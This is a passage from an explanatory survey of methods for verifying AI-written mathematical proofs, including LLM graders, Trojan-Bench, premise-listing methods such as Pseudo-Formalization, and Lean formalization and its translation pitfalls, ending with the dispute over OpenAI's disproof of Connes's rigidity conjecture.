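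The twelve prompts had to be run separately. When Naik and colleagues merged them into one long prompt and ran it once, the models did about as well as with an ordinary prompt. Running the best single prompt twelve times and taking a vote also did worse than the mixed ensemble. A whole-proof checker therefore seems to do better by reading the proof several times, with a different question each time, than by reading it once with a long checklist.

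### What a reference solution adds

Olympiad graders usually have a correct solution and a marking scheme, which lists the points for each part of the argument. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) measured how much each one helps a model grade proofs. Experts graded 435 model-written proofs from 0 to 7, and six models graded the same proofs. With neither aid, the grades from OpenAI's o3 differed from the experts' by 1.68 points on average. The average difference fell to 1.33 with a reference solution, 1.07 with a marking scheme and 0.96 with both.

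The marking scheme was the more useful aid for all six models, and five of them did best with the scheme alone. Part of the gain may come from grading by the experts' standard, since the experts had used the same schemes and o3's accuracy fell when Ma and colleagues substituted different ones. The aids helped most with bad proofs. Without the aids, o3 overscored proofs worth 0 to 2 points by an average of 1.7 points.

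Trojan-Bench, which Ospanov and colleagues described in October 2026, is a harder test for graders. Its human-made part consists of 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Its makers started from correct solutions and inserted errors that should lower the score by a chosen number of points. Two experts then graded every solution independently and resolved their disagreements.

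Ospanov and colleagues measure agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. Agreement between the two experts was 0.76. The best model result was 0.53 without help and 0.69 with a reference solution and a marking scheme. The latter is just below the 0.70 minimum for automated scoring that Ospanov and colleagues take from educational testing.

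The table shows some of the models, each grading every solution 16 times and reporting its most frequent grade.

| Grader | No help | Reference solution and marking scheme |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.42 | 0.28 |

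With only 48 solutions, small differences between models mean little. The newest models tested, from DeepSeek's V4 family, date from April 2026, so stronger graders now exist.

The last three models in the table did worse with help than without it. In one extreme case, the experts gave 0 points to a solution about dividing cupcakes among people. Without help, Kimi K2.5 gave it 0.69 points on average and listed six major faults, including a misunderstanding of the graph that the argument depends on. With the marking scheme, it gave the same solution full marks in all 16 attempts.

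GPT-5 mini made a subtler mistake when grading a solution to the same problem. It gave no points for the faulty definition of the graph and flagged the later steps as dependent on that definition, but still gave those steps partial credit.

Ospanov and colleagues explain this as a difference between global and local scoring. A model that gives the whole proof a single grade has to consider how an early error affects everything after it. A marking scheme divides the task into separate decisions, and weaker models then award points for familiar theorem names and outlines. The same model graded the same solution better when it had to weigh the parts together, which supports judging the whole proof.

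The two studies seem to conflict, since even GPT-4o, the weakest grader in Ma and colleagues' test, did better with a marking scheme. The difference may come from how the proofs were produced. Ma and colleagues used proofs that models had written from scratch, while the flawed solutions in Trojan-Bench began as correct ones and still follow the same outline. A grader that only matches a solution to the marking scheme will find many matches in these solutions.

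A reference proof can also cause false alarms. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge compared AI proofs with a human proof that also covered a case involving cubes. The judge marked three AI proofs as incomplete for omitting that case, but two experts found that they proved the statement as given. The experts confirmed the other 26 errors the judge reported.

Trojan-Bench does not show which types of error graders miss. Ospanov and colleagues count the inserted errors by type (27 logical gaps, 18 misapplied theorems, 12 conceptual errors, 8 computational slips and 6 incomplete justifications), but their results measure only agreement on the total grade. Showing which types graders miss would require results for each type, like those in ADVANCEDMATHBENCH.

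### Long and plausible proofs

Critics of whole-answer review object that pages of correct routine work in a long, fluent proof build the reader's trust, so the reader passes too quickly over the one step that matters. Ma and colleagues found something similar when they inspected the mistakes of their best grader, which combines five runs of o3. It gave too much credit to solutions that followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods, even when their central claims were false. It also treated some fatal errors as minor gaps in justification.

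Mahdavi and colleagues show that a checker can judge many proofs correctly from superficial features alone. They wrote a rule that accepts a proof only if the problem doesn't mention a triangle and the text contains three hyphens in a row. On a test set from the Open Proof Corpus, the rule was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. It worked because language models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which produced more correct proofs than the others, separate sections with hyphens.

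This makes a good score on this kind of test weak evidence of mathematical understanding, though it doesn't prove that language models judge proofs by these features. When Mahdavi and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B to judge proofs, its scores on proofs rose sharply, but its precision on problems with numerical answers hardly changed. They suspect that it had mostly learned to recognise the style of a bad proof.

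Neither study varied the length of a proof while keeping the mathematics the same, so the effect of length itself remains uncertain.

Supporters of whole-answer review reply that a reader can go through the whole proof without being swayed by how well it is written. Srivastava's objection to Question 4 depends on which facts the argument uses, so more polished prose would not answer it. The specialised prompts also keep the reader from relying on a general impression, because they ask for a counterexample to each lemma or an exact statement of what the proof has established.

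Ospanov and colleagues go further with MABGrader, a method in which the model must write the best possible defence of every grade from 0 to 7. The same model then scores the defences, judging the promising ones more often. This forces the model to argue for a 0 even when the proof looks convincing. MABGrader raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts from 0.45 to 0.63. For one cupcake solution that the experts had graded 0, Gemini's most frequent grade had been 6, and MABGrader chose 0. But the method requires a reference solution and a marking scheme, so in its present form it can't judge a proof of a new theorem.

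## The case for writing out every premise before checking

A hidden premise is hard to catch because there is no calculation to repeat or reference to look up and, if the author never states it, no sentence to question. Each step can look normal, and so can the argument as a whole. Some researchers would therefore rewrite the proof before anyone judges it, listing the assumptions behind every claim, and then check whether each claim follows from its own list.

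The earlier step "Dividing a² + b² ≥ 2ab by ab gives a/b + b/a ≥ 2" has two premises after rewriting: a and b are nonzero real numbers, and a² + b² ≥ 2ab. Neither gives the sign of ab, so the division fails the check. If the problem says that a and b have the same sign, the rewriter adds that condition to the list and the division passes. The rewriter only has to list what the proof has, and the checker can then see that a premise is missing even if the rewriter didn't notice.

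Listing premises before checking is an older idea than AI proofs of research problems. In *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), a model had to list the smallest set of premises needed for each step of its solution, because irrelevant premises seemed to distract a checker reading the entire solution. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) uses a language model to identify which earlier steps each step depends on after the solution is written.

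Later methods also look for premises that appear nowhere in the solution. *VeriCoT* (2025) translates each step into formal logic. If a step doesn't follow from the earlier statements, a language model proposes the missing premises, and the method keeps those that don't contradict anything so far. This is a weak test, since a false premise can be consistent with everything before it, but the reader can at least read the premise and judge it. *Audit-of-Understanding* (2025) checks premises before the model writes a solution. The model lists what a solution would need, labels each item as given, inferred or missing, and rejects the items that lack support.

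### First Proof Question 1

Question 1 of First Proof's first round, from Martin Hairer, is a good research-level example of the effect of a hidden premise. It compares two probability measures, which assign a probability to each set of outcomes. Two measures are equivalent if they give probability zero to exactly the same sets, as two bell curves with different centres do. They are mutually singular if some set has probability 1 under one measure and 0 under the other, as with the uniform distributions on the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3.

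Hairer's question is about random fields on a three-dimensional torus, a box whose opposite faces join up. The Φ⁴₃ measure μ comes from quantum field theory and describes a field that interacts with itself. Adding the same smooth function ψ to every field gives a shifted measure, and Hairer asks whether it is equivalent to μ. Hairer and Jacopo Peroni prove that the two measures are mutually singular unless ψ is zero everywhere.

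Abouzaid and colleagues report that a model reached the opposite answer by starting from a false premise and reasoning correctly from there. Written out in full, such an argument has four lines:

1. μ is equivalent to ν, the measure for a field without interactions (the "free field").
2. Shifting ν by a smooth function gives an equivalent measure.
3. Shifting both measures in line 1 shows that shifted μ is equivalent to shifted ν.
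4. So μ is equivalent to ν, which is equivalent to shifted ν, which is equivalent to shifted μ.

Lines 2 to 4 are sound, but line 1 is false. It is very plausible because the same statement is true in two dimensions. Hairer and Peroni explain that this equivalence breaks down, in a certain sense, at dimension 8/3, so three dimensions is just past the limit. For the shifted measure the limit is dimension 3, and the problem is to determine which side of it the answer falls on. A checker who half remembers the two-dimensional theorem may accept line 1 as background, and nothing later in the proof gives them a reason to recheck it.

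A citation doesn't necessarily help. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro answered the question by quoting a note from Hairer's homepage. The answer described the note as containing a detailed proof, but the note has only a very short sketch.

An argument for the correct answer can have a hidden premise too. Hairer and Peroni describe a tempting argument that compares formulas for the densities of the two measures. One term in the comparison grows without limit, which suggests, correctly, that the measures are mutually singular. But the argument assumes that if such formulas don't converge, the measures don't either, which is false. On the interval from 0 to 1, take a density proportional to exp(−n cos(nx)). As n grows, the exponent swings between ever larger extremes, but the probability gathers in ever more closely spaced peaks, and the measures converge to the uniform distribution. A checker who compared only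 the final answer with the correct one would miss the false premise.

### An audit of eight proofs

In June 2026, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee examined how hidden premises appear in complete proofs. They gave Questions 1, 2 and 5 to Gemini 2.5 Flash with one of First Proof's prompts and obtained eight proofs; a ninth attempt hit a usage limit. None of the eight was correct. Their citation lookup, described earlier, did not confirm that any citation was invented. But a manual reading showed that every proof depended on at least one claim that it neither proved nor supported with a relevant source.

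| Proof | Unsupported claim | Telltale phrase | Did the detector find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, run 1 | μ is equivalent to the free-field measure | "fundamental result" | Yes |
| Question 1, run 2 | Averages of the field's corrected square and cube are finite | "standard result" | Yes |
| Question 1, run 3 | Powers of a shifted field expand as in ordinary algebra | None | No |
| Question 2, run 1 | An integral formula still holds after the question modifies the integral | None | No |
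| Question 2, run 2 | No choice of functions can cancel certain infinite values | "fundamental result" | Yes |
| Question 5, runs 1 and 3 | Results about the classical slice filtration carry over to a new setting | None | No |
| Question 5, run 2 | The required test follows from the definition and a "standard argument" | "follows directly", "standard argument" | Yes |

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee criticise the "standard result" in the second proof for glossing over how the corrections behave under a shift. Hairer and Peroni's solution suggests a more basic objection. Part of the "standard result" is false, because in three dimensions the corrected cube of the free field is too irregular to have finite averages of this kind.

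The detector in the last column first searches the proof for phrases that often introduce an unsupported claim, including "well-known", "clearly" and "follows immediately". It then sends each matching sentence, with a 300-character window of surrounding text, to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The model confirms a hidden premise only if the claim is nontrivial, the argument depends on it, and the visible text contains no proof or citation for it.

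The search matched six sentences. The model confirmed five of them, from four proofs, and manual reading confirmed all five. The sixth sentence appealed to an elementary fact, and the model never judged it because a formatting error crashed the confirmation stage.

The four proofs that escaped detection contain no telltale phrase about the claim in question, so the program never sent the relevant sentence to the model, and a better model in the second stage would not have helped. The third proof for Question 1, for example, relies on a step that looks like school algebra, following the pattern of (u + ψ)³ = u³ + 3u²ψ + 3uψ² + ψ³. This formula is correct for numbers, but powers of this field are infinite, and mathematicians make sense of them by subtracting infinite corrections. Shifting the field changes those corrections, so in three dimensions the formula fails without further adjustment.

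Banerjee and Bhattacharjee estimate that a second search comparing each named theorem's conditions with the setting of the proof would have caught three of the four. The fourth, an algebraic formula, has no name to look up, and they think catching it would probably take a symbolic calculation.

### Limits of the audit

Eight proofs can't establish how common hidden premises are. All eight had them, but even if the proofs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would reach down to 63%, and the interval for the detector's 50% recall would run from 16% to 84%. The proofs aren't independent, because they cover only three questions. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also chose those questions because they saw hidden premises or fabricated citations in First Proof's comments on earlier answers.

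A single reader decided which claims counted as hidden premises, and those decisions were also the answer key for the detector. According to the paper's summary, all eight proofs use phrases such as "fundamental result" or "standard argument", but according to its own account of each proof, the premises in four of them have no such phrase.

The detector's recall depends even more on how a hidden premise is defined. Three of the four proofs it missed use real results outside the setting where those results hold, so under the definitions given earlier they are misapplied theorems. Excluding them leaves five of the eight proofs with a hidden premise. The detector caught four of these and missed only the proof with the algebraic formula, where the premise is implicit. The 50% recall therefore mostly reflects misapplied theorems, which a search for phrases is unlikely to catch.

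Gemini 2.5 Flash was also a mid-range model from 2025, and newer systems are far better at research problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems in the October 2026 round, according to First Proof. But newer systems can still leave premises unsupported. In the June 2026 round, Abouzaid and colleagues found that solutions sometimes based a key claim on "standard arguments" without justification.

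### Pseudo-Formalization

A phrase search can only find premises that the author announces. Slim Barkallah, Luke Bailey and colleagues at Stanford rewrite the entire proof instead. Their method, which they introduced in May 2026 in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, borrows its structure from languages such as Lean but keeps the wording of ordinary mathematics. A language model divides the proof into modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and a proof of that conclusion. The short proof of the inequality might look like this:

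| Module | Premises | Conclusion | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a and b are real | a² + b² ≥ 2ab | Expand (a − b)² ≥ 0 and add 2ab to both sides |
| 2 | a and b are nonzero and have the same sign | ab > 0 | Two numbers of the same sign have a positive product |
| 3 | a and b are nonzero and have the same sign | a/b + b/a ≥ 2 | Divide the result of module 1 by ab, which is positive by module 2 |

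The dependency graph has an arrow from each module to every module whose conclusion it uses, so here the arrows run from 3 to 1 and from 3 to 2. A separate tree shows which modules inherit premises from a larger result. If a theorem begins "Let a and b have the same sign", the modules below it can use that condition without repeating it. Each module has at most one parent, so it can't inherit conflicting premises from two places.

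The dependency graph must have no cycles. If module 1 also used module 3, the arrows would lead from 3 to 1 and back again, and the proof would be circular. Reasoning can also be circular when the graph has no cycle. An earlier example started from the claim that x + 1/x ≥ 2 for every positive x and then substituted x = a/b. Its graph has a single arrow, even though the general claim is equivalent to the conclusion. The rewriting still helps here, because it gives the general claim its own module, where the space for a proof is empty.

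A language model then checks the modules one at a time. For each module, it receives the premises, including inherited ones, and the statements of any modules that the proof cites. It takes the cited statements as true and checks whether the proof establishes the conclusion. It must also confirm that each cited module's premises hold where the proof uses that module.

A check of this kind stays short even when the proof is long. If a module's premises, conclusion and proof each take up at most L characters, and modules nest at most D levels deep, then a module has at most D ancestors. It can cite at most L other modules, since each citation takes at least one character. The checker therefore reads at most about L × (L + D + 1) characters, however many modules the proof has. Barkallah and colleagues expect short checks to be more accurate because language models often do worse on longer inputs.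 In their tests, the average check did not get longer as proofs grew. A short check can still be hard, though, because a short module can contain very difficult mathematics.

Barkallah and colleagues give an example from an attempt at Problem 6 of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. An early result shows that a set S can't contain both d and −d. Lemma 5.1 then uses this as if it proved that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the early result but not the stronger claim. Someone reading the whole solution could easily remember the early result as stronger than it was. The rewritten proof puts the exact wording of that result next to the step that uses it, and the checker rejected the lemma.

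After the modules run, another call to the model, the calibrator, compares the objections with the original proof and selects which to report.

### Checking a theorem's conditions

When a research proof uses a theorem from outside the proof, Barkallah and colleagues instruct the checker to find the exact statement in a credible source, list its conditions one at a time, and explain why each one holds or fails. The checker must also confirm that the theorem's conclusion is strong enough for the proof. If it can't confirm a condition, it must report an error.

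For the earlier proof that applied the inequality of means to a and b, such a list would show which condition fails, so the author would know what to fix. It would also help with the missed proof for Question 2. The integral formula in that proof is a real theorem, but it is about an integral without the extra "twist" that is the whole point of the question.

These instructions also apply to results that a proof uses without citing a source. For Question 1, the checker would need a source stating that μ and ν are equivalent in three dimensions. That claim is false, so a careful search should fail to find one, but a careless checker might accept the two-dimensional theorem without checking its conditions, which include the dimension.

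*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), which evaluates models on randomly sampled conjectures, uses similar audit instructions. The checker restates the exact claim, summarises the strategy "without improving it", and checks the hypotheses of each outside result. It must also list any minor details it supplied itself, which is a sensible precaution against the silent repairs that Naik and colleagues found.

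### Results on three collections of proofs

Barkallah and colleagues compared their method, Pseudo-Formalization, with an ordinary reading, in which the same model looks for errors in the original text. On the 200 olympiad-level proofs in Hard2Verify, they ran GPT-5.4 mini eight times with each method and counted a step as rejected if any run rejected it. Both methods found about 90% of the wrong steps, but Pseudo-Formalization wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof. When judging whole proofs, Pseudo-Formalization rejected more of the flawed ones, but its precision was not consistently higher.

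Another test used 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that their authors had later acknowledged. In one paper, the author withdrew the proof of a lemma because it left out one of the two equations that define a surface, and the author no longer knew whether the main result was true. After eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini, Pseudo-Formalization and ordinary reading both still missed roughly 40% of the known errors, but Pseudo-Formalization found more and raised fewer objections that matched no known error. Some of those unmatched objections may be right, since authors don't acknowledge every mistake. But an objection counted as a success if it pointed to the right theorem, even if the stated reason was wrong.

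The third collection avoids this last problem by using the referee reports from First Proof's second round, which explain what is wrong. Barkallah and colleagues dropped one system whose solutions had many errors, then kept only the solutions that referees unanimously considered essentially flawless or unanimously sent back for major revisions. This left 16 proofs, of which 3 were sound and the other 13 contained 24 errors in total. Both methods used GPT-5.5 with web search and began by checking whether the submission proved the problem as posed. The table gives the results of a single run.

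| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reading | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Pseudo-Formalization | 0.66 | 0.77 |

The difference in recall is about three of the 24 errors. GPT-5.5 also decided whether each objection matched an error in the referee reports. Barkallah and colleagues inspected eight of the matches it had accepted for their method and disagreed with two. If the same share of all matches is wrong, the true recall is noticeably lower, and the three-error lead could shrink or disappear. Keeping only the proofs on which referees agreed may also have removed the subtlest errors.

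Barkallah and colleagues don't break these results down by class of error, so the numbers don't show how well the method finds hidden premises. Some of the referees' objections do concern hidden premises. One submission needed to show that a symmetry reverses a certain relation between geometric objects, but it asserted this without any calculation or argument.

The method is expensive. It cost about 17 cents per proof on Hard2Verify, compared with 2 cents for an ordinary reading, and 97 cents on the mathematics papers, compared with 9. About half of the Hard2Verify cost came from rewriting the proofs and comparing the rewritten versions with the originals.

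To find out which parts matter, Barkallah and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time on Hard2Verify.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Skip the comparison between rewritten and original proof | Slightly worse, and about a quarter cheaper |
| Check the rewritten proof in one call, not module by module | Worse, but still better than an ordinary reading |
| Accept every objection without the calibrator's review | Worse than an ordinary reading |
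| Check each original step separately, with the full solution in view | Needs six runs, or about 56 calls per solution, to reach the recall of one ordinary reading |
| Check each original step with only the problem in view | Worse still |

The last two rows show that splitting the work into many small calls doesn't explain the gain. Those tests used about as many calls as the module checks, but they checked the original steps without rewriting them. The single-call comparison also suggests that stating the premises clearly helps even when the model reads everything at once. However, the result in the last row is partly a product of Hard2Verify's labels, because a checker that sees only one step can't know whether that step inherits an earlier error.

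### When the rewriting changes the proof

A model might repair a proof while rewriting it. For example, it might add "which is positive" after "dividing by ab", and the checker would then approve an argument that the author never gave. The model might also leave out a condition that the original included, which would cause a false alarm.

Models leave out conditions when they restate mathematics. *MathlibLemma* (2026) describes an audit of machine-written lemma statements in Lean. Human experts could not prove 31 of the statements, and 25 of those lacked a necessary hypothesis or were otherwise incomplete. Writing new lemmas differs from copying the premises of an existing proof, but both require stating every condition.

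Barkallah and colleagues try to prevent such changes with strict instructions. The rewriter must not add or drop anything, and for research proofs it must write "None" where the original asserts a step without a reason. A separate call compares the modules with the original and sends any discrepancies back for correction. On Hard2Verify the rewriter gets three attempts, then checking proceeds even if discrepancies remain.

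Skipping this comparison made the results only slightly worse. That could mean the rewriter seldom changes a proof, or that the comparison misses many changes because the same model does both the rewriting and the comparing. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The calibrator seems to matter more, because without it the method did worse than an ordinary reading. Many objections to the modules were apparently not errors in the original proof. But on Hard2Verify the calibrator could also grade the original steps from scratch and report errors the module checks had missed, so some of its benefit comes from rereading the original. In the First Proof test it had a narrower job and could dismiss an objection only by quoting a passage from the original that supplied the missing reasoning.

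A more direct solution is for models to write proofs in this format from the start, so nobody has to translate them. Barkallah and colleagues suggest training models to do this. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee similarly propose that, before showing anyone a proof, a system should derive every important claim from stated premises, support it with a source it has checked, or mark it as unverified.

### Conventions that experts leave unstated

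Every premise depends on others, so nobody could write out all of them. Mathematicians rely on shared conventions, and a checker that ignores them will reject sound proofs, as Sun's agent did by not assuming that a group was linear.

Barkallah and colleagues respond by distinguishing kinds of missing justification. In the Hard2Verify test, the checker calls a missing argument a "genuine gap" if closing it would take a substantial new argument, and an "acceptable elision" if the step is correct and obvious to an expert. For research proofs, the checker may accept standard background that an expert referee would grant without a citation, unless that background is the crux of the module's own conclusion. It may fill small gaps but may not add a condition to the theorem or weaken its conclusion.

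The rule gives a sensible result if the whole four-line argument for Question 1 is in one module, with the equivalence of μ and shifted μ as its conclusion. Line 2, about shifting the free field, is textbook material that most specialists would accept without a source. The conclusion depends on line 1, so that line needs a proof however familiar it sounds. But the checker has to understand the argument to see this difference, and the result can depend on how the rewriter divides the proof. If line 2 had its own module, it would be the crux of that module and would need a proof too. Someone still has to understand the whole proof, even when every premise is written out.

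The checker wrongly flagged fewer steps in olympiad proofs when it listed premises, which suggests that listing them need not make a checker too strict. But olympiad problems state nearly all of their conditions, so their proofs seldom depend on unwritten conventions. Research proofs do depend on them, and the First Proof collection has only three sound proofs, too few to measure how often the method would reject a proof that specialists accept.

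## The case for proofs checked by computer

In a proof assistant, every premise, including conventions that experts leave unstated, has to be in the statement, in a library of earlier proofs, or proved on the spot. A program checks each step by fixed rules, so the verdict doesn't depend on how attentive a reader is or how convincing the prose sounds. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has built much of his career around the proof assistant Lean, told Fortune (2026) that language models tend to bridge gaps in long proofs with plausible filler. Lean rejects proofs with such gaps.

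About a century ago, David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier statements, A and "A implies B" (Nesterov, 2026, *Can AI truly prove anything?*). Proof assistants make this standard practical because software fills in most of the tiny steps.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean needs two lines to state the inequality from the earlier examples:

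```
theorem ratio_sum (a b : ℝ) (h : 0 < a * b) :
    2 ≤ a / b + b / a
```

The first line declares real numbers a and b and gives the name h to the assumption that ab is positive, which means a and b are nonzero and have the same sign. The second line is the conclusion.

The author builds the proof with commands called tactics, while Lean keeps a list of the open goals and the facts available for each. The tactic `ring`, for example, proves identities in ordinary algebra, while `apply` uses an existing theorem and turns any conditions that still need proof into new goals. A faulty tactic can't get a false theorem accepted. *From Solvers to Research* explains that acceptance depends on the kernel, a program that checks the detailed proof the tactics produce.

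In that detailed proof, a theorem works like a function. It takes as inputs the objects it is about and a proof of each of its conditions, and it outputs a proof of its conclusion. For example, the theorem that lets an author divide an inequality by c takes a proof that c is positive as an input. The kernel checks that each proof given as an input proves the required condition, and that the final output proves exactly the statement at the top.

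### What the check rules out

Arithmetic slips are the simplest case. If a model expands (a − b)² as a² − 3ab + b², neither `ring` nor any other tactic can prove the equation, because it is false.

Circular reasoning fails in Lean because a proof can use only theorems that Lean has already accepted. The earlier example of disguised circular reasoning started from the claim that x + 1/x ≥ 2 for every positive x. The author would first have to prove that claim separately.

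Citing the invented "Harmon's ratio lemma" produces an error message because the library has no theorem of that name. Citing a real theorem that nobody has formalised produces the same message, so the author must either prove the theorem or openly assume it.

Lean stops both misapplied theorems and hidden premises by requiring a proof of each condition. An author who applies the inequality of means to a and b must prove that a and b are nonnegative, but can't, because both may be negative. Dividing by ab requires a proof that ab is positive, which h supplies. In First Proof's Question 1, the "fundamental result" that μ is equivalent to the free-field measure would become a goal that can't be proved, because it is false in three dimensions.

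Lean doesn't accept "clearly" as a justification, so a logical leap leaves a goal unproved. An author can write `sorry`, a placeholder that lets the rest of the file run, but Lean then reports the proof as incomplete. A local-to-global gap also leaves a goal unproved. The theorem covers every pair with ab positive, so an argument that covers only pairs that are close together doesn't finish the proof.

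That accounts for seven of the eight classes. Lean only partly prevents the eighth, in which the proof solves a different problem from the one posed. The proof must establish the formal statement, but that statement may not match the problem the mathematician had in mind.

### When the formal statement is not the intended one

If the translator forgets the hypothesis h, the statement is false for numbers of opposite sign, so every attempt to prove it fails and somebody will probably notice the mistake. If the translator instead adds an unneeded hypothesis, such as requiring a and b both to be positive, Lean accepts a correct proof of a theorem that omits pairs such as −1 and −2. In general, a mistranslation that weakens the theorem is more likely to go unnoticed than one that makes it false.

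In *FormalRx*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) sort mistranslations into 28 types, which they developed after reviewing about 2,000 faulty translations by hand. The types fall into three groups. Semantic errors change the logic or the mathematical objects, and constraint errors change the conditions under which the claim holds. Implementation errors come from differences between Lean's conventions and ordinary mathematics. For natural numbers, for instance, Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0 and rounds division down. The table applies one error from each group to the inequality.

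| Group | Mistake in the translation | Resulting statement |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | "Some a and b" instead of "all a and b" | True, but a = b = 1 is enough to prove it |
| Constraint | a and b must both be positive | True, but it omits negative pairs |
| Implementation | a and b are natural numbers | False, because 2/3 + 3/2 becomes 0 + 1 |

Models make errors like these in practice. For *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025), two experts reviewed 100 formal statements written by models, and one common mistake was translating only one direction of an "if and only if". Widely used test collections also contain such errors. Wang and colleagues left out two of them, miniF2F and ProofNet, because earlier studies had found significant mismatches in them.

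Wang and colleagues also trained a small model to detect mistranslations. They had Claude Sonnet 4 insert errors into 17,825 correct translations, then kept only the faulty statements that still compiled in Lean. On a held-out set, their model scored an F1 of 0.88 for deciding whether a translation was faithful and 0.71 for naming the type of error. That accuracy is useful for screening but falls well short of the certainty Lean gives about the proof itself. Errors that a model inserts on request may also be easier to find than those it makes by accident.

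A definition can change a theorem's meaning without changing its wording. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example that defines n as the smallest natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. No such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But Lean's standard function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. The translation sets n to 0, so Lean accepts a theorem about 1/(n + 1), which is undefined in the original text.

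Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can decide in general whether definitions of this kind refer to anything, even one that could solve the halting problem (determining whether any given program will ever stop). This result has limited practical importance because a translator can require a proof that n exists before using it and give up when it finds none. Such a translator would sometimes fail on a sound text, but it wouldn't make this mistake.

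Carelessness is probably the more immediate problem. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined parts of the translation. Jack McCarthy looked at one book, in which Meta counted 56% of the target statements as formalised, and he found none without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the statements proved from an algebraic geometry book were exactly those already in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Meta had mainly used other AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful to the books.

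### Added assumptions

A Lean proof can also depend on axioms that its author added. Anyone could declare the inequality itself as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Lean can list every axiom behind a theorem, so this is easy to detect if somebody looks.

One project on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, publishes such a list. In 1946, Paul Erdős conjectured that, for some constant C, at most n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The project proves that no constant works, and its list contains only Lean's three standard axioms and no `sorry`. According to the project's description, the theorem is weaker than another formal version, in which the number of pairs must reach n^(1 + δ) for a fixed positive δ. Both versions refute the conjecture, so "Lean has checked the disproof" would be true of either.

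The Lean community has discussed fixing formal statements in advance. In a December 2025 discussion, Rute (2025) described a proposal by Elliot Glazer to put each open problem in a separate file. Anyone could then paste in a claimed solution and see whether it had changed the statement or assumed extra axioms. Rute sympathised but thought the format suited mainly people who can't run Lean properly themselves. (Lean can have bugs too, including one, since patched, that let Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) display a fake proof as checked.)

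### The dispute over Connes's rigidity conjecture

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results by an internal model, with Lean proofs. One disproved a conjecture that Alain Connes made in the early 1980s. Mathematicians can build an algebra of operators, called a von Neumann algebra, from any group (a set with an operation that can be undone, such as the symmetries of an object). Different groups sometimes give the same algebra. Connes conjectured that this never happens for a group that has both infinite conjugacy classes, which make it far from commutative, and Kazhdan's property (T), a strong form of rigidity.

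A small example shows how an algebra can lose information about its group. The four two-digit binary numbers form a group under addition without carrying, in which any number plus itself is 00. They form a different group if the digits carry and any overflow is dropped, because four copies of 01 must then be added to reach 00. Both groups have the same von Neumann algebra, since the algebra of a finite commutative group depends only on the number of elements. Connes's conditions exclude groups this small.

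In *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*, Zhou (2026) explains that OpenAI's "binary-carry" construction relies on a related effect. The construction combines one fixed group H with different commutative groups. In the basic pair, one commutative group has elements of order four, like 01 in the second kind of addition, while in the other, every element added to itself gives zero. H has no elements of finite order apart from the identity, so this difference remains after each is combined with H, and the two combined groups are not the same. But H acts in equivalent ways on the spaces that determine the algebras, so the algebras are the same.

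J. L. Nielsen objected that the objects in OpenAI's Lean code did not match those in the conjecture. The abstract of Nielsen's paper, quoted in a September post by theHigherGeometer (2026), calls the disproof invalid and the conjecture still open. Nielsen traced the construction through 37,000 lines of code, identified "two independent paths to failure", and formalised both in Lean without any `sorry`.

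Both sides had Lean proofs, and each is a correct proof of its own formal statement. If Nielsen's theorems really contradicted OpenAI's, Lean's logic would be inconsistent. More likely, the two sets of theorems are about different objects, or at least one doesn't mean what its author believed. Somebody has to settle such a dispute by comparing the definitions with the conjecture, which running Lean again can't do.

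Connes's conjecture is false whatever the outcome of Nielsen's objection, because Zhou's paper disproves it with a different pair of groups. The paper's construction changes how H acts but keeps the same commutative group. Zhou had a preliminary manuscript by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement, and posted the paper in August. GPT-5.6 Sol and other AI tools found most of the construction, and Zhou then revised and checked the argument, using Lean for selected parts. *Lean Pool* (2026), an archive of formalised mathematics, also lists a conditional formalisation of Zhou's counterexample, meaning one that assumes some results.

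Zhou's result does not validate OpenAI's Lean definitions. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, point out that it also doesn't reproduce OpenAI's stronger theorem, which gives an infinite family of different groups with the same algebra. According to MathWorld, that family answers Sorin Popa's later question of whether only finitely many such groups can share an algebra. The audit has one assessment of this chapter, which found the construction sound apart from notation and exposition. It doesn't discuss Nielsen's paper, and the Sienickis organised the reviews they summarise, so the assessment is favourable but limited evidence on the definitions.

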